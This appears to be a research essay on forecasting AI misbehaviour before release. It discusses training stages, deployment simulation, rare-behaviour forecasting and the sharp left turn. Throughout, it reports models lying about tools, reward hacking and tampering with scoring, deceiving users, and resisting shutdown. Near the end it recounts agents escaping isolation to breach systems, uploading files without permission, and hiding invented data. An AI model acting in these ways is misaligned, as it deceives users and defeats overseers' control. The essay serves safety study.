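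When developers can't predict when a transition will happen, the safest policy is to test the model at regular intervals and save checkpoints. Regular tests limit how much the model can change before anyone notices, and checkpoints let developers go back to an earlier version. Knowing the order of stages would allow fewer, better-timed tests, but so far the best-established orders are for simple language skills in small models.

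Interventions may also have to continue after the danger seems to have passed. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) describes a way to prevent emergent misalignment by constraining some of a model's internal features during fine-tuning. The method worked for one pass through the data, but misalignment returned with longer training.

The most useful changes to detect during training would be reliable warning signs of later ones. Hoogland and colleagues found that the heads that later formed the induction circuit began to work together during the second stage, before any measurable change in the model's outputs or in what the heads attended to. Schreiber and Goldstein cite work by Arnold and Lörch in which style and persona changed before any loss of alignment. The loss of alignment made up only about 3% of the total change in behaviour.

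*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning, reports that in several runs of one AI agent, the number of turns per task rose sharply about fifteen training steps before the reward collapsed. The guide recommends saving the model as soon as this number passes about 1.5 times its usual level, then lowering the learning rate. Developers would notice a reward collapse anyway, but a misaligned model might keep earning a high reward.

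Other candidates are less promising. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models often became less truthful, and that this change tracked task learning more closely than misalignment did. But only 5 of the 15 affected runs showed both problems, so a truthfulness test would miss some misaligned models and flag others that were not misaligned.

A developer may be able to tell before fine-tuning which questions to test the model on afterwards. Zhang and colleagues used a model's internal response to each question before fine-tuning to predict how aligned its answer would be after fine-tuning. Their predictions explained 20% to 50% of the variation between questions. They had to fit the predictor to the fine-tuned model's scores on other questions, so it cannot yet replace a trial fine-tuning run.

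### What a smooth loss can hide

Stages also make extrapolation less reliable. In the worked example, someone who tested the network at 10,000, 30,000 and 100,000 samples would find the same solution each time. By 300,000 samples the network would have switched to the other solution, so a forecast extrapolated from those three results would be wrong. The switch would lower the loss by only 0.01, which is less than the average error of the Marin team's loss forecasts, so even a good forecast of the loss would not reveal it.

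If Michaud and others are right that models learn many skills abruptly and at different times, a smooth loss curve may hide many of these abrupt changes. Murfet told Filan that identifying stages from the loss curve alone would have felt like guesswork, although some of its small bumps made sense once his team had found the stages by other means.

The record so far consists mostly of transitions that researchers identified after the run had finished.

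| Change | Setting | When researchers identified it |
|---|---|---|
| Order of simple language skills | Language model, 3 million parameters | Afterwards, from the complete $\lambda$ curve |
| Steps towards the right goal | Mouse in a grid | Theory predicted steps and a rising $\lambda$, but not their dates |
| Closing brackets | Pythia-1B | Afterwards, from saved checkpoints |
| Misalignment from insecure code | Models up to 671 billion parameters | Afterwards, by testing saved checkpoints |
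| Turn in the weights as a sign of misalignment | Qwen2.5-14B | Turner's team proposed the sign beforehand, and it failed in new runs |
| Jump in turns before a collapse | One AI agent | Afterwards, from several runs |

The free-energy formula could in principle predict when a network will switch to a new solution, but this requires knowing the loss and $\lambda$ of that solution. Nobody can measure those in the network itself before the switch. Developers might estimate them from smaller models that have already switched, but that would be another extrapolation across model size. Murfet said it was still unclear whether such transitions matter in very large models.

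## Forecasting misbehaviour from samples

Developers who cannot predict how a model will change during training can still sample its behaviour once training is over. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) describes how OpenAI replays old conversations with a new model and uses how often it misbehaves to forecast its misbehaviour after release. This method, called deployment simulation, needs no theory of training or curve fitted to smaller models. Because it needs the finished model, it can inform the decision to release a model but comes too late for the decision to train it.

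OpenAI has checked these forecasts against real use, so they are probably the best case so far for basing release decisions on prediction without theory. But OpenAI built the models and holds the user conversations, so outsiders cannot rerun the main test.

### How deployment simulation works

Williams and colleagues describe five steps, in which X is the candidate for release and Y is the model already in use.

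1. They draw a random sample of recent conversations with Y and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. They have X write the next reply.
3. They run an automated audit on the replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. They add any new kinds to the list, fix a grading procedure for each kind, and measure how often it occurs. This rate is the forecast.
5. After release, they apply the same grading to real conversations with X and compare the rates.

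The method was tested on about 1.3 million conversations with four models (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) from August 2025 to March 2026. The conversations came from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data. The sample excluded business accounts, API traffic and conversations with attached files, so the results may not hold for those uses.

Of the 20 categories on the list, eleven were disallowed content, such as hateful text or help with violent crime. The other nine were mostly forms of deception, such as inventing the output of a tool. GPT-5 Thinking graded the replies.

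### What the forecasts got right and wrong

A developer will first want to know whether a kind of misbehaviour is about to become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared their simulation with OpenAI's usual test, a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Across three releases, the real rate of some disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them, and the usual test in 7.

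The gap is partly due to extremist content. No model gave an unsafe answer to the usual test's prompts on this subject, so the test could not indicate a direction, which explains three of its six misses. Without extremism, the score is 9 of 10, against 7 of 10 for the usual test. Nine of the 13 cases come from releases whose outcomes were already available when the researchers ran the simulation.

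The simulation also forecasts the rates themselves. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would be 15 or 6.7. Some errors were much larger. The table shows some forecasts for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
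|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The method did well at forecasting lying about tools: the rate tripled, and the simulation showed the increase in advance. Its worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The real rate was 21 times the forecast, and assuming no change from GPT-5.2 would have been more accurate. Williams and colleagues concede that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

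Five of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 were off by more than a factor of two. All five were too low, which is the more dangerous error for a release decision.

### The preregistered test

Williams and colleagues preregistered a comparison of the simulation with OpenAI's usual test, and a harder one with the assumption that every rate stays the same as the previous model's. They published three versions of their results because they improved the simulation after GPT-5.4's release and later corrected two errors. The $p$-value is the probability of a result at least this favourable if the simulation had no real advantage.

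| Version of the forecasts | Beat the previous model's rate | Beat the usual test |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed on 6 March, before release | 11 of 20 categories, $p = 0.64$ | 7 of 9, $p = 0.13$ |
| Revised on 20 April, before anyone on the team saw the outcomes | 12 of 20, $p = 0.20$ | 8 of 9, $p = 0.006$ |
| Corrected after they saw the outcomes | 11 of 20, $p = 0.66$ | 6 of 9, $p = 0.047$ |

The first hypothesis therefore failed. The second looks better, but Williams and colleagues say that the final figure should not count as confirmation, because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. One correction fixed a mistyped rate that had made the simulation look better than it was. Only the March forecasts were made entirely before release, and they supported neither hypothesis at the usual 5% level. To its credit, the team published all three versions.

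The simulation gave a better forecast than the previous model's rate in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. This is a real advantage because large changes matter most. But nobody knows before release which categories will change this much, so a developer can't use the simulation only where it works better.

### Where the errors come from

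To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 answer conversations from its own deployment. If $r(5.4 \to 5.2)$ is the rate at which GPT-5.4 misbehaves in replayed GPT-5.2 conversations, and $r(5.4)$ its real rate, then

$$\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4)} = \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)} \times \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r(5.4)}$$

The first factor on the right is the error from a change in what users ask, and the second is the error from an unrealistic simulation. The two errors can cancel, so a forecast may look good overall despite containing both.

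The second factor caused most of the largest errors. With a perfectly realistic simulation, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the cause was a system for generating replies that differed from ChatGPT's, and they say they have since fixed the problem. If they are right, the next forecasts should be noticeably better. OpenAI applied the method before a release in April, but its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) still called it experimental and warned of sometimes significant biases.

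In the typical category, the rate also varied more during one model's deployment than between that model and the next, although OpenAI was changing the model's instructions during that time. Forecasting from only the most recent conversations might therefore reduce the error caused by changes in use.

### Whether the model can tell

Real conversations are useful partly because they do not look like tests. Williams and colleagues compared GPT-5.2's behaviour in real use, in simulation and in traditional tests.

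| Measure | Real use | Simulation | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, shown the conversation afterwards, calls it a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
| The model's reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| The model reasons about how it is overseen | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76.0% |

Obvious features, such as exam-style questions, made the traditional tests easy to recognise. The simulation looked about as much like a test as real use did. However, GPT-5.2 was continuing conversations from its own deployment, while in a real forecast a new model continues conversations that an older model began. The new model might notice replies that it would not have written.

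Agents are harder to simulate because they act through tools. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to forecast, so Williams and colleagues had a second model simulate the tools' responses. They tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. At first, a judge model mistook the simulated session for the real one only 11.6% of the time. After they gave the simulator the original session, the code as it stood at the time, records of past tool responses and read-only access to network services, the figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

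OpenAI used this version before releasing GPT-5.5 and estimated that the new model was slightly more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in several categories, though nearly all the cases were minor. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, OpenAI also found many of the misbehaviours it reported for a later model, GPT-5.6, through deployment simulation.

### A version for outsiders

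Researchers outside OpenAI can't replay its private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations that users of a free chatbot service agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these, and their estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. They also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in a given category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

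Sheahan and Carroll (2026) looked more closely at this version in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* and found that 95% of the forecasts fell within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Grading without the model's reasoning, as an outsider usually must, raised the average error for misalignment only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. But errors were about 37 times larger in the six categories closest to the work agents do than in the rest, probably because WildChat contains little such work.

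They also ranked 15 models from four companies, with GPT-5.4 as the judge. Eleven of these models also appeared in a ranking based on Petri, Anthropic's tool for staging difficult situations, and the two rankings placed them in almost the same order. Sheahan and Carroll, who work for OpenAI, acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. A second judge gave nearly the same order, but it was also an OpenAI model.

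### Forecasting rare behaviour

Replaying conversations works poorly for rare failures. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million, but it would happen about 100 times a day in a service with a billion daily conversations. OpenAI says its method can't measure anything rarer than about one in 200,000 messages.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tried to forecast misbehaviour too rare to show up in ordinary tests. They measured each query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the query produces the unwanted behaviour. If that chance is 1%, a test that asks the query once will probably miss the behaviour, but the probability still shows how close the model is to failing.

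The more queries people send, the higher the probability of the worst one is likely to be. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests how it should grow. If $p(n)$ is the elicitation probability that only one query in $n$ exceeds, then under fairly general conditions and for large $n$

$$-\ln p(n) \approx k\,n^{-d}$$

Jones and colleagues fitted the constants $k$ and $d$ to the ten highest probabilities in a small test and extended the fitted line to larger numbers of queries. Suppose the worst query in 100 has a probability $p$ of one in a million of producing the misbehaviour, and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of one in 10,000. Then $-\ln p$ falls from 13.8 to 9.2, a factor of 1.5, and the formula divides it by 1.5 again for every further tenfold increase in queries.

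| Queries | Probability for the worst query | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.000001 | test |
| 1,000 | 0.0001 | test |
| 10,000 | 0.002 | forecast |
| 100,000 | 0.017 | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 0.065 | forecast |

A tester who asked each of the 1,000 queries once would almost certainly see no misbehaviour. The forecast is that a set of a million queries would include one that elicits the misbehaviour in about 1 of every 15 attempts.

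Jones and colleagues tested this on model-written requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they forecast the worst of 90,000 queries from only 900, the result was within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. Across all their settings the figure was 72%, and the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts missed by far more than a factor of ten. The probabilities were mostly tiny. The forecasts were too low only 34% of the time, so unlike OpenAI's they tended to err on the cautious side.

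A similar test used multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying the model's own weights elsewhere. The average error in the forecast probability was 0.05, but it rose to 0.14 when no query in the small test had made the misaligned answer the more likely one, which is when a developer most needs a forecast.

The longest of these forecasts covered a thousandfold increase in queries, because generating more queries to check the forecasts against would have cost too much. A service that handles billions of queries would need a longer extrapolation, and the experiments can't show whether the line stays straight that far.

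### Measuring probabilities cheaply

Measuring elicitation probabilities by asking the same question thousands of times is expensive, so Jones and colleagues mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence. This misses every other way of giving the same instructions.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to five small models with safety training. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. Over 10,000 attempts per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. The paper also shows how to estimate this risk with less computation.

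Their solution is importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version, collect answers from that version, and correct for the difference:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p_{\text{target}}(x_i)}{p_{\text{unsafe}}(x_i)}\, h(x_i)$$

Here $x_1, \ldots, x_k$ are the answers from the unsafe version, $h$ is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, and the fraction is the original model's probability of giving that answer divided by the unsafe version's. Suppose the unsafe version answers harmfully 20% of the time, and each harmful answer is 2,000 times less likely from the original model. Then 500 samples contain about 100 harmful answers, and the estimate is $100 \times 0.0005 / 500 = 0.0001$. Sampling the original model 500 times would most likely give no harmful answers. In tests, the method matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.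 It requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't apply it to most commercial models.

Rewording a request could greatly change the probability of a harmful answer. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, that probability was about one in 8 million, but for the worst of 25 ordinary rewordings it was 28%. A developer who tests only one wording of each request can therefore badly underestimate the risk. When Angell and colleagues used many wordings, their estimates from 30% of the queries predicted the worst case among the other 70% well. But they split the queries at random, so nearly every request had rewordings in both groups, and the test gives little evidence about how well the method works on new kinds of requests.

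### What the forecasts assume

All these methods assume that future queries will resemble past ones. Jones and colleagues varied only the number of queries, not the kind. They note that attackers may adapt their queries to the model, which a sample of past queries would not reflect. The WildChat forecasts had large errors for agents' work, which suggests how inaccurate a forecast can be when usage changes.

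The methods also assume that the behaviour is on the list or that an audit will find it. Calculator hacking is the only new misalignment that Williams and colleagues know of in the ChatGPT conversations they studied. They found that their audit would have caught it before GPT-5.1's release, but they ran this check after the release, and the behaviour was fairly common.

OpenAI's tests for GPT-5.5 were less reassuring. Researchers removed the description of a category of misbehaviour from the instructions of the model that monitors coding agents, to see whether it would still flag such cases. On a severity scale from 0 to 4, it still rated 95% of the serious cases 2 or higher, but it rated fewer than half 3 or higher, and human reviewers mostly looked at cases rated 3 or 4. OpenAI says it is adding review stages to catch unusual cases with lower ratings. Detecting deception also often depends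 on reading the model's reasoning, which would stop working if later models reasoned less openly.

Finally, deployment simulation assumes that the new model is similar enough to its predecessor that people will use it in much the same way. The four models in the study came from one series and appeared within about seven months. Williams and colleagues say their results are not evidence that the method would work after a sudden jump in capability. If a new model could run a laboratory or a company's accounts without supervision, people would ask it to, and few such requests would appear in conversations with its predecessor.

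## Whether critical decisions fall outside the measured range

Deployment simulation works only while people use a new model much as they used the old one. All forecasts need some similarity of this kind between the cases that researchers measured and the case they want to predict. An AI model can differ from the measured cases in at least five respects, which are the dimensions of a regularity's measured range:

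- scale, meaning the size of the model and the compute that went into training it
- training method, which includes the architecture, the data and the mix of pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning
- ability to act, meaning what the model can do and which tools, permissions and running time it has
- deployment setting, meaning who uses the model, for what purpose and with which safeguards
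- rarity, meaning the lowest rate at which the researchers' sample could have shown the behaviour at all

A forecast can lie inside the range on some of these dimensions and far outside it on others.

| Forecast | Scale | Training method | Ability to act | Setting | Rarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's loss, from small models | outside, by at least 10,000 times | inside | irrelevant | inside | irrelevant |
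| GPT-5.4's misbehaviour in chat, from replayed conversations | inside | inside | inside | inside | inside, down to about 1 in 200,000 messages |
| The worst of many harmful queries, from a small test | inside | inside | inside | inside | outside, by up to 1,000 times |
| Misbehaviour in agents' work, from old public chats | inside | inside | outside | outside | inside |
| Deception by a model ten times larger, from staged tasks | outside, by 10 times | inside | probably outside | outside | depends on the number of tasks |

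How far a forecast extends beyond the measured range is a poor guide to the size of its error. OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss extended furthest, and the company reports that it was highly accurate. The forecasts from public chats used samples from the same models whose behaviour they predicted, yet their errors were about 37 times larger in the categories closest to agents' work than in the rest. Training loss seems to stay predictable across a large change in scale, while misbehaviour depends heavily on what a model can do and the setting it works in.

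A combination of conditions can fall outside the measured range even when each condition has been measured separately. Suppose a developer has tested small models with and without tools, but large models only without them. The small models take unauthorised actions in 1 in 10,000 tasks without tools and 2 in 10,000 with them, and the large models do so in 1 in 10,000 without tools. If size and tools act separately, the rate for large models with tools should be about 2 in 10,000. If tools become dangerous only when a model is good enough to exploit them, the rate could be far higher. Five dimensions with two levels each make 32 combinations, and a developer who starts from one combination and changes one dimension at a time measures only six.

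### Why critical decisions may always need extrapolation

A decision is critical if a mistake could cause enormous, irreversible harm. The argument that such decisions fall outside the measured range has three premises.

1. Researchers observed the known regularities in models that could not have caused a catastrophe.
2. Critical decisions concern models that could.
3. Added ability changes which behaviours pay off.
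4. So a pattern that held in the weaker models need not continue in the stronger ones.

The premise about payoffs needs the most explaining. Training reinforces whatever earns a high score, and a behaviour that fails for a weak model may succeed for a strong one. Suppose honest work on a hard task earns a model 0.5 points on average. The model could instead tamper with the scoring, which earns 1 point if it succeeds and costs 1 point if it fails. If the chance of success is $q$, tampering earns on average

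$$q \cdot 1 + (1-q)(-1) = 2q - 1$$

which beats honest work when $q$ is above 0.75. Four models with success chances of 5%, 20%, 40% and 60% would all do better by working honestly. A fifth with a chance of 80% would do better by tampering. If training fitted each model perfectly to these payoffs, the developer would measure no tampering in the first four models and constant tampering in the fifth, although the ability behind it rose smoothly. Raising the penalty for failure from 1 point to 3 would only move the threshold to 87.5%.

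Real training does not optimize models so perfectly. Models sometimes try things that don't increase their reward, so weaker ones would probably tamper occasionally, which would provide some warning. If honest work also became more rewarding as ability grew, models might never switch to tampering.

Other behaviours may have no counterpart in weaker models. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues mention the "Queen's dilemma", in which an AI system learns from its data that humans make worse decisions than it does. It could then gradually give human input less weight without openly contradicting anyone, leaving people with only the appearance of oversight. A model that makes worse decisions than people do would have little reason to learn to discount their input, so counting disobedient answers in weak models would not forecast this behaviour.

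The conclusion is only that the pattern need not continue. It removes the support for the developer's curve without showing that the true values lie above it, and some kinds of misbehaviour might become rarer with ability. A forecast can also fail without a sudden switch, since a sum of power laws bends away from a line fitted to small models.

### The first high-stakes attempt

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about advanced AI, makes a stronger claim in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). He compares alignment to mastering any other scientific field, which people have done many times, and does not think it is extraordinarily difficult. Boilermakers and bridge engineers could study their disasters, but Soares thinks people probably have to master alignment before they have spent much time with generally intelligent systems, because he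 expects a fatal accident within a few years of their arrival unless somebody takes drastic action.

Testing can't fully replace this experience. In Soares's example, a country wants to know whether Bob would abuse power as its dictator, so it first makes him mock dictator of a town, where the townspeople can still throw him out. Watching him there gives little idea of what he would do with an army, because he has never had one. An AI system that could really overpower its developers would likewise face a choice that no test had offered it.

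This argument counts against theories as well as rules of thumb. A new theory of AI could agree with every laboratory result and still fail in the first case that mattered, just as Newton's mechanics passed centuries of tests but would misdirect a spacecraft travelling near the speed of light. For Soares, this is one reason to ask as little as possible of the first powerful systems, since Newton's theory is good enough to put a satellite into orbit. The advice is just as useful to developers who rely on regularities, because they can sometimes choose a task within the measured range when they can't extend it.

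The strength of the argument depends on how suddenly the stakes rise. If harm grows gradually with ability, developers will get many attempts with moderate stakes before one that could be fatal.

### The sharp left turn

Soares expects a sudden change he calls the sharp left turn. Alignment Forum's *Sharp Left Turn* defines it as a scenario in which an AI's abilities generalise across many domains as it trains, but the alignment properties that held at earlier stages do not.

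Soares describes an imaginary company that trains AI systems in video games. The systems learn to pursue goals that the operators describe in English, to let certain characters remove them from a game, and to avoid stripping the landscape of resources. They answer moral questions as well as they answer any others. The company concludes that alignment was easy. Then one system becomes general enough to master fields far beyond its training. What it learned about accurate thinking still works in those fields, but it starts trying to avoid shutdown and deceives the company when that helps.

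His explanation is that many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think, but nothing comparable pushes a system's aims towards the ones its developers wanted. Since almost any aim is harder to achieve after a shutdown, he expects the system to lose the habit of accepting shutdown as it gets better at pursuing its aims.

His main evidence is an analogy with evolution, which is only a single example. Natural selection favoured apes that left more descendants, and it gave them hunger and sexual desire because these helped them do so. When their human descendants became able to reason about reproduction, they did not adopt it as their goal, and they invented condoms. Critics reply that evolution only shaped the brain's learning machinery, and that training a neural network is more like the learning through which each person acquires tastes during a lifetime.

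Soares also predicts that systems will keep improving on measures of alignment before the turn, and that this will create a false sense of security. Optimists predict the same improvement, so a curve that shows less misbehaviour in each larger model, as Canale found for false answers, doesn't favour either view. Soares admits that sceptics will probably stay unconvinced until it is too late, and he does not consider this a convenient property of his view. A technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, as could seeing systems pass certain levels of ability without a turn. He doesn't specify the levels but hopes to recognise them when he sees them, which makes his forecast very hard to score.

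Others have argued instead that alignment generalises *further* than ability. Steven Byrnes reviews the dispute in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* and reaches a mostly pessimistic conclusion. He traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how much autonomy AI systems will have and how closely people will supervise them. Under close supervision, people can correct a model whenever it meets something new, so the measured range grows as the model is used. A model that works alone for days may meet many new situations between corrections.

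### Equal test results, different behaviour

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues point out that networks matching on the training data may still behave differently elsewhere, so new conditions are a concern even without a sudden change.

Suppose a company trains a model to release confidential files only to staff who have permission. One solution, A, looks up the person's permission. Another, B, checks whether the request came through the company's official form. In the training data, everyone with permission used the form and nobody else did. The company then runs 10,000 tests of the same kind, and a network with either solution passes them all. By Bayes' rule,

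$$\frac{P(A \mid \text{tests})}{P(B \mid \text{tests})} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \times \frac{P(\text{tests} \mid A)}{P(\text{tests} \mid B)}$$

Both solutions make a perfect score certain, so the last fraction is 1 and the tests don't change the odds. Ten million more tests of the same kind wouldn't either. A single request through the form from someone without permission would distinguish the two solutions, but the company has to think of trying it.

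Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues conclude that standard testing cannot provide assurance about widely deployed, general systems. They argue that even if the intended behaviour fits the training data best, the model may instead learn a simpler shortcut that complies in most cases. Compressing a model to run on a phone or a robot trades some performance for simplicity, which could favour the shortcut further. Because safety fine-tuning is easy to undo, they also suspect that the structures behind alignment may be more fragile in new conditions than those behind core abilities. In reinforcement learning, the training conditions also shift as the model changes, because its actions help determine the data it learns from.

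None of this shows how often equal scores hide an important difference. The best evidence that they sometimes do is Dubiński's ten copies of GPT-4.1, which were made with the same recipe but ranged from 0% to 90% on the same question format. Developers can design tests to catch the differences they think of, but they remain exposed to the others, which are likely to matter in a new setting.

### Overlap between successive models

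One reply is that critical decisions concern models similar to those already measured, because each model resembles its predecessor and developers do not jump from a harmless model to a catastrophic one. A tenfold increase in compute is just over three doublings, so a developer who tests after every doubling never extrapolates by more than a factor of two in scale.

Soares has faced a similar objection, that somebody will have a slightly weaker system before anyone has one that can threaten the world. He answers that evolution was also continuous, yet humans far surpassed other animals on measures such as airspeed, altitude and cargo weight. People have replied that human culture caused that jump, and that AI won't make a similar one because it will arrive in a world that already has culture. Soares does not settle the argument.

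The overlap reply mostly concerns scale, but a developer can also take a large step without changing a model's size, by giving it a network connection or other models to work with. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki 2026), an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, dates the first promising results on scaling the training of reasoning models to mid-2023. Three years later, such models operate computers, work with each other and carry out research projects. Pachocki expects that the next few years will probably bring further jumps of equal or larger size (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026). He also thinks it is getting harder to know exactly how capable a model is, because it can surpass people in some respects and not in others. If he is right, developers may not know how much two successive models overlap.

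### Weaker models' failures as rehearsals

Another reply addresses the premise that the data come from models that could do no great harm. Weaker models also fail, with smaller consequences, and developers can learn from those failures before the consequences grow. The premise is also becoming less true. According to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*, OpenAI now describes its models as able to find and exploit weaknesses across multiple computer systems if safeguards are insufficient. This is well short of a catastrophe but far more serious than a wrong answer in a chat.

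A rehearsal is useful if the failure first appears in a mild form, someone notices it, and the mild form resembles the dangerous one. In the example of the five models, there would have been no mild form. The reply relies on cases like the boiler that lost three rivets at sea.

### Studying the transition itself

It may also be possible to predict when a pattern will break by studying how networks change. The essay *Science of Deep Learning more tractably addresses the Sharp Left Turn* argues that researchers who assume more about future systems can show more about them, but are more likely to be wrong. In its view, assuming that future systems will resemble the language models of 2023 is too much, and assuming only that they will be agents of some kind is too little to make progress. It proposes assuming that they will be neural networks and looking for regularities in how networks learn.

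It applies this to the sharp left turn using the hypothesis that networks learn many separate skills, roughly in order of usefulness. If a small core of general intelligence existed, a network could learn it quickly and would gain a lot from it, so it would learn the core early. A huge leap late in training would then be unlikely.

The essay presents this as a plausible hypothesis that other researchers contest. Even if it is true, it covers only skills that arrive suddenly. In the tampering example, the behaviour changes because a slowly improving skill has become worth using. A comment below the essay adds that AI systems may eventually design successors that do not learn as today's networks do, and regularities about neural networks would not cover these successors. Still, such regularities should hold more widely than a curve fitted to one company's models, and researchers can test them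 on systems that exist now.

### The Hugging Face incident and who had predicted it

In July 2026, during internal cybersecurity tests with certain safeguards disabled, models at OpenAI bypassed the controls isolating them from the internet and broke into the company's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) confirmed that the agents coordinated the attack over several days. According to ITPro, METR counted about 700 such agents among 1,200 that were supposedly isolated. OpenAI describes the actions as an unintended by-product of the models' attempts to solve the tests.

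The incident loosely fits Soares's warning four years earlier that AI systems' abilities would outgrow their trained restraint. But he gave no date or probability, and he described a system that resists shutdown after a leap in ability. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes the intrusion to models that resorted to misaligned strategies on hard tasks.

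A known regularity came closer to predicting this case. In reward hacking, a model finds a way to a high score that its developers did not intend, and OpenAI's technical report calls this a common problem in training and evaluations. A developer who extended this pattern would have correctly expected new models to cheat on some hard tests. But even a perfect forecast of the rate of cheating would not have prepared the developer for how far the models might go, because their greater ability to act had changed what cheating could lead to.

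OpenAI's published forecasts covered ordinary chats and its employees' coding sessions. A cybersecurity test with safeguards off differs from both in setting and in the model's ability to act, so it was outside the forecasts' range whatever the model's size. The technical report also concludes that OpenAI's production guardrails would have detected the incident as unsafe. Leaving them off during the test was a mistake that OpenAI could have avoided without any theory of deep learning.

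Weaker failures had come first, as the optimists' reply requires. Agents had communicated with each other in unexpected ways in May, and their activity caused an outage in early July. But the people in a position to learn from these failures didn't do so in time. ITPro reports that OpenAI admitted early signs "could have triggered an earlier response" and that it did not understand the full scale of what it was seeing.

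According to Wallstreetcn's Chinese summary of Pachocki's essay, the agents kept to a rule against manipulating people but broke other principles. Pachocki uses this to illustrate that rewarding good conduct works in the situations that training covered but breaks down in unfamiliar ones. The summary also reports him saying that OpenAI has no satisfactory theory of how intelligence generalises and is unlikely to get one soon without help from more powerful AI. If so, some critical decisions will have to be made without such a theory.

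OpenAI went further on 28 September, writing in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured arguments about the risks of AI can't easily match the rigour of those for aircraft and reactors because of the "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability". This matters because few organisations have more data on successive models, and the overlap between those models has evidently not removed the surprises. But OpenAI gave no measurement of how much was new at each level, and a company has some motive to blame the technology for a lack of rigour.

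Outsiders can't yet measure it either. *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* (Hürriyet Daily News) describes six more reports of misbehaviour during training or evaluation, which OpenAI published on 16 September. One model uploaded a file of research data to the internet without permission so that it could cite the file in its answer. Another left itself instructions to invent missing financial data and hide this from the user. OpenAI said the reports describe individual cases and don't indicate how often such behaviour occurs. The reports show developers what to look for, but nobody can fit a curve to six incidents without knowing how many attempts they came from.

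## When the model responds to being measured

Kepler forecast that Mercury would cross the Sun in November 1631. The forecast could not affect the planet's motion, so Gassendi could test it by observing whether the crossing happened. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's *Performative Prediction* (2023), the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that forecasts about society lack this advantage, because any economic forecast with enough authority would change what people do, and so change the outcome.

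AI models are in some ways more like Morgenstern's economy than like planets. Their training text can include papers about how researchers test AI, and developers choose between versions of a model partly by test results. A capable model may also recognise a test while taking it. These can all produce reactivity, in which a measurement, or knowledge of it, changes the thing measured.

### Reactivity and other errors

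Suppose a model deceives users in 0.2% of staged tasks but in 1% of similar conversations in real use. The model may be reacting to being measured, but the gap could have other causes.

| Possible cause | What would have happened | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement noise | The developer ran too few tasks | Run more tasks |
| Test-data leakage | The training data contained these tasks and good answers to them | Write new tasks of the same kind |
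| Change of conditions | Real users ask for different things | Test on requests from real users |
| Reactivity | The model recognised the tasks as tests and behaved better | Give the model the same request with and without signs of a test |

Running more tasks reduces noise, but if the model is reacting to the test, the extra tasks only give a more precise estimate of the wrong number. The causes can also combine, since a model that saw a test during training may recognise it more easily.

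### Regularities that break when people use them

Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once a government relies on it for control. People now usually state Goodhart's law as the claim that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. A benchmark may track a model's general ability well until developers start training models to do well on it.

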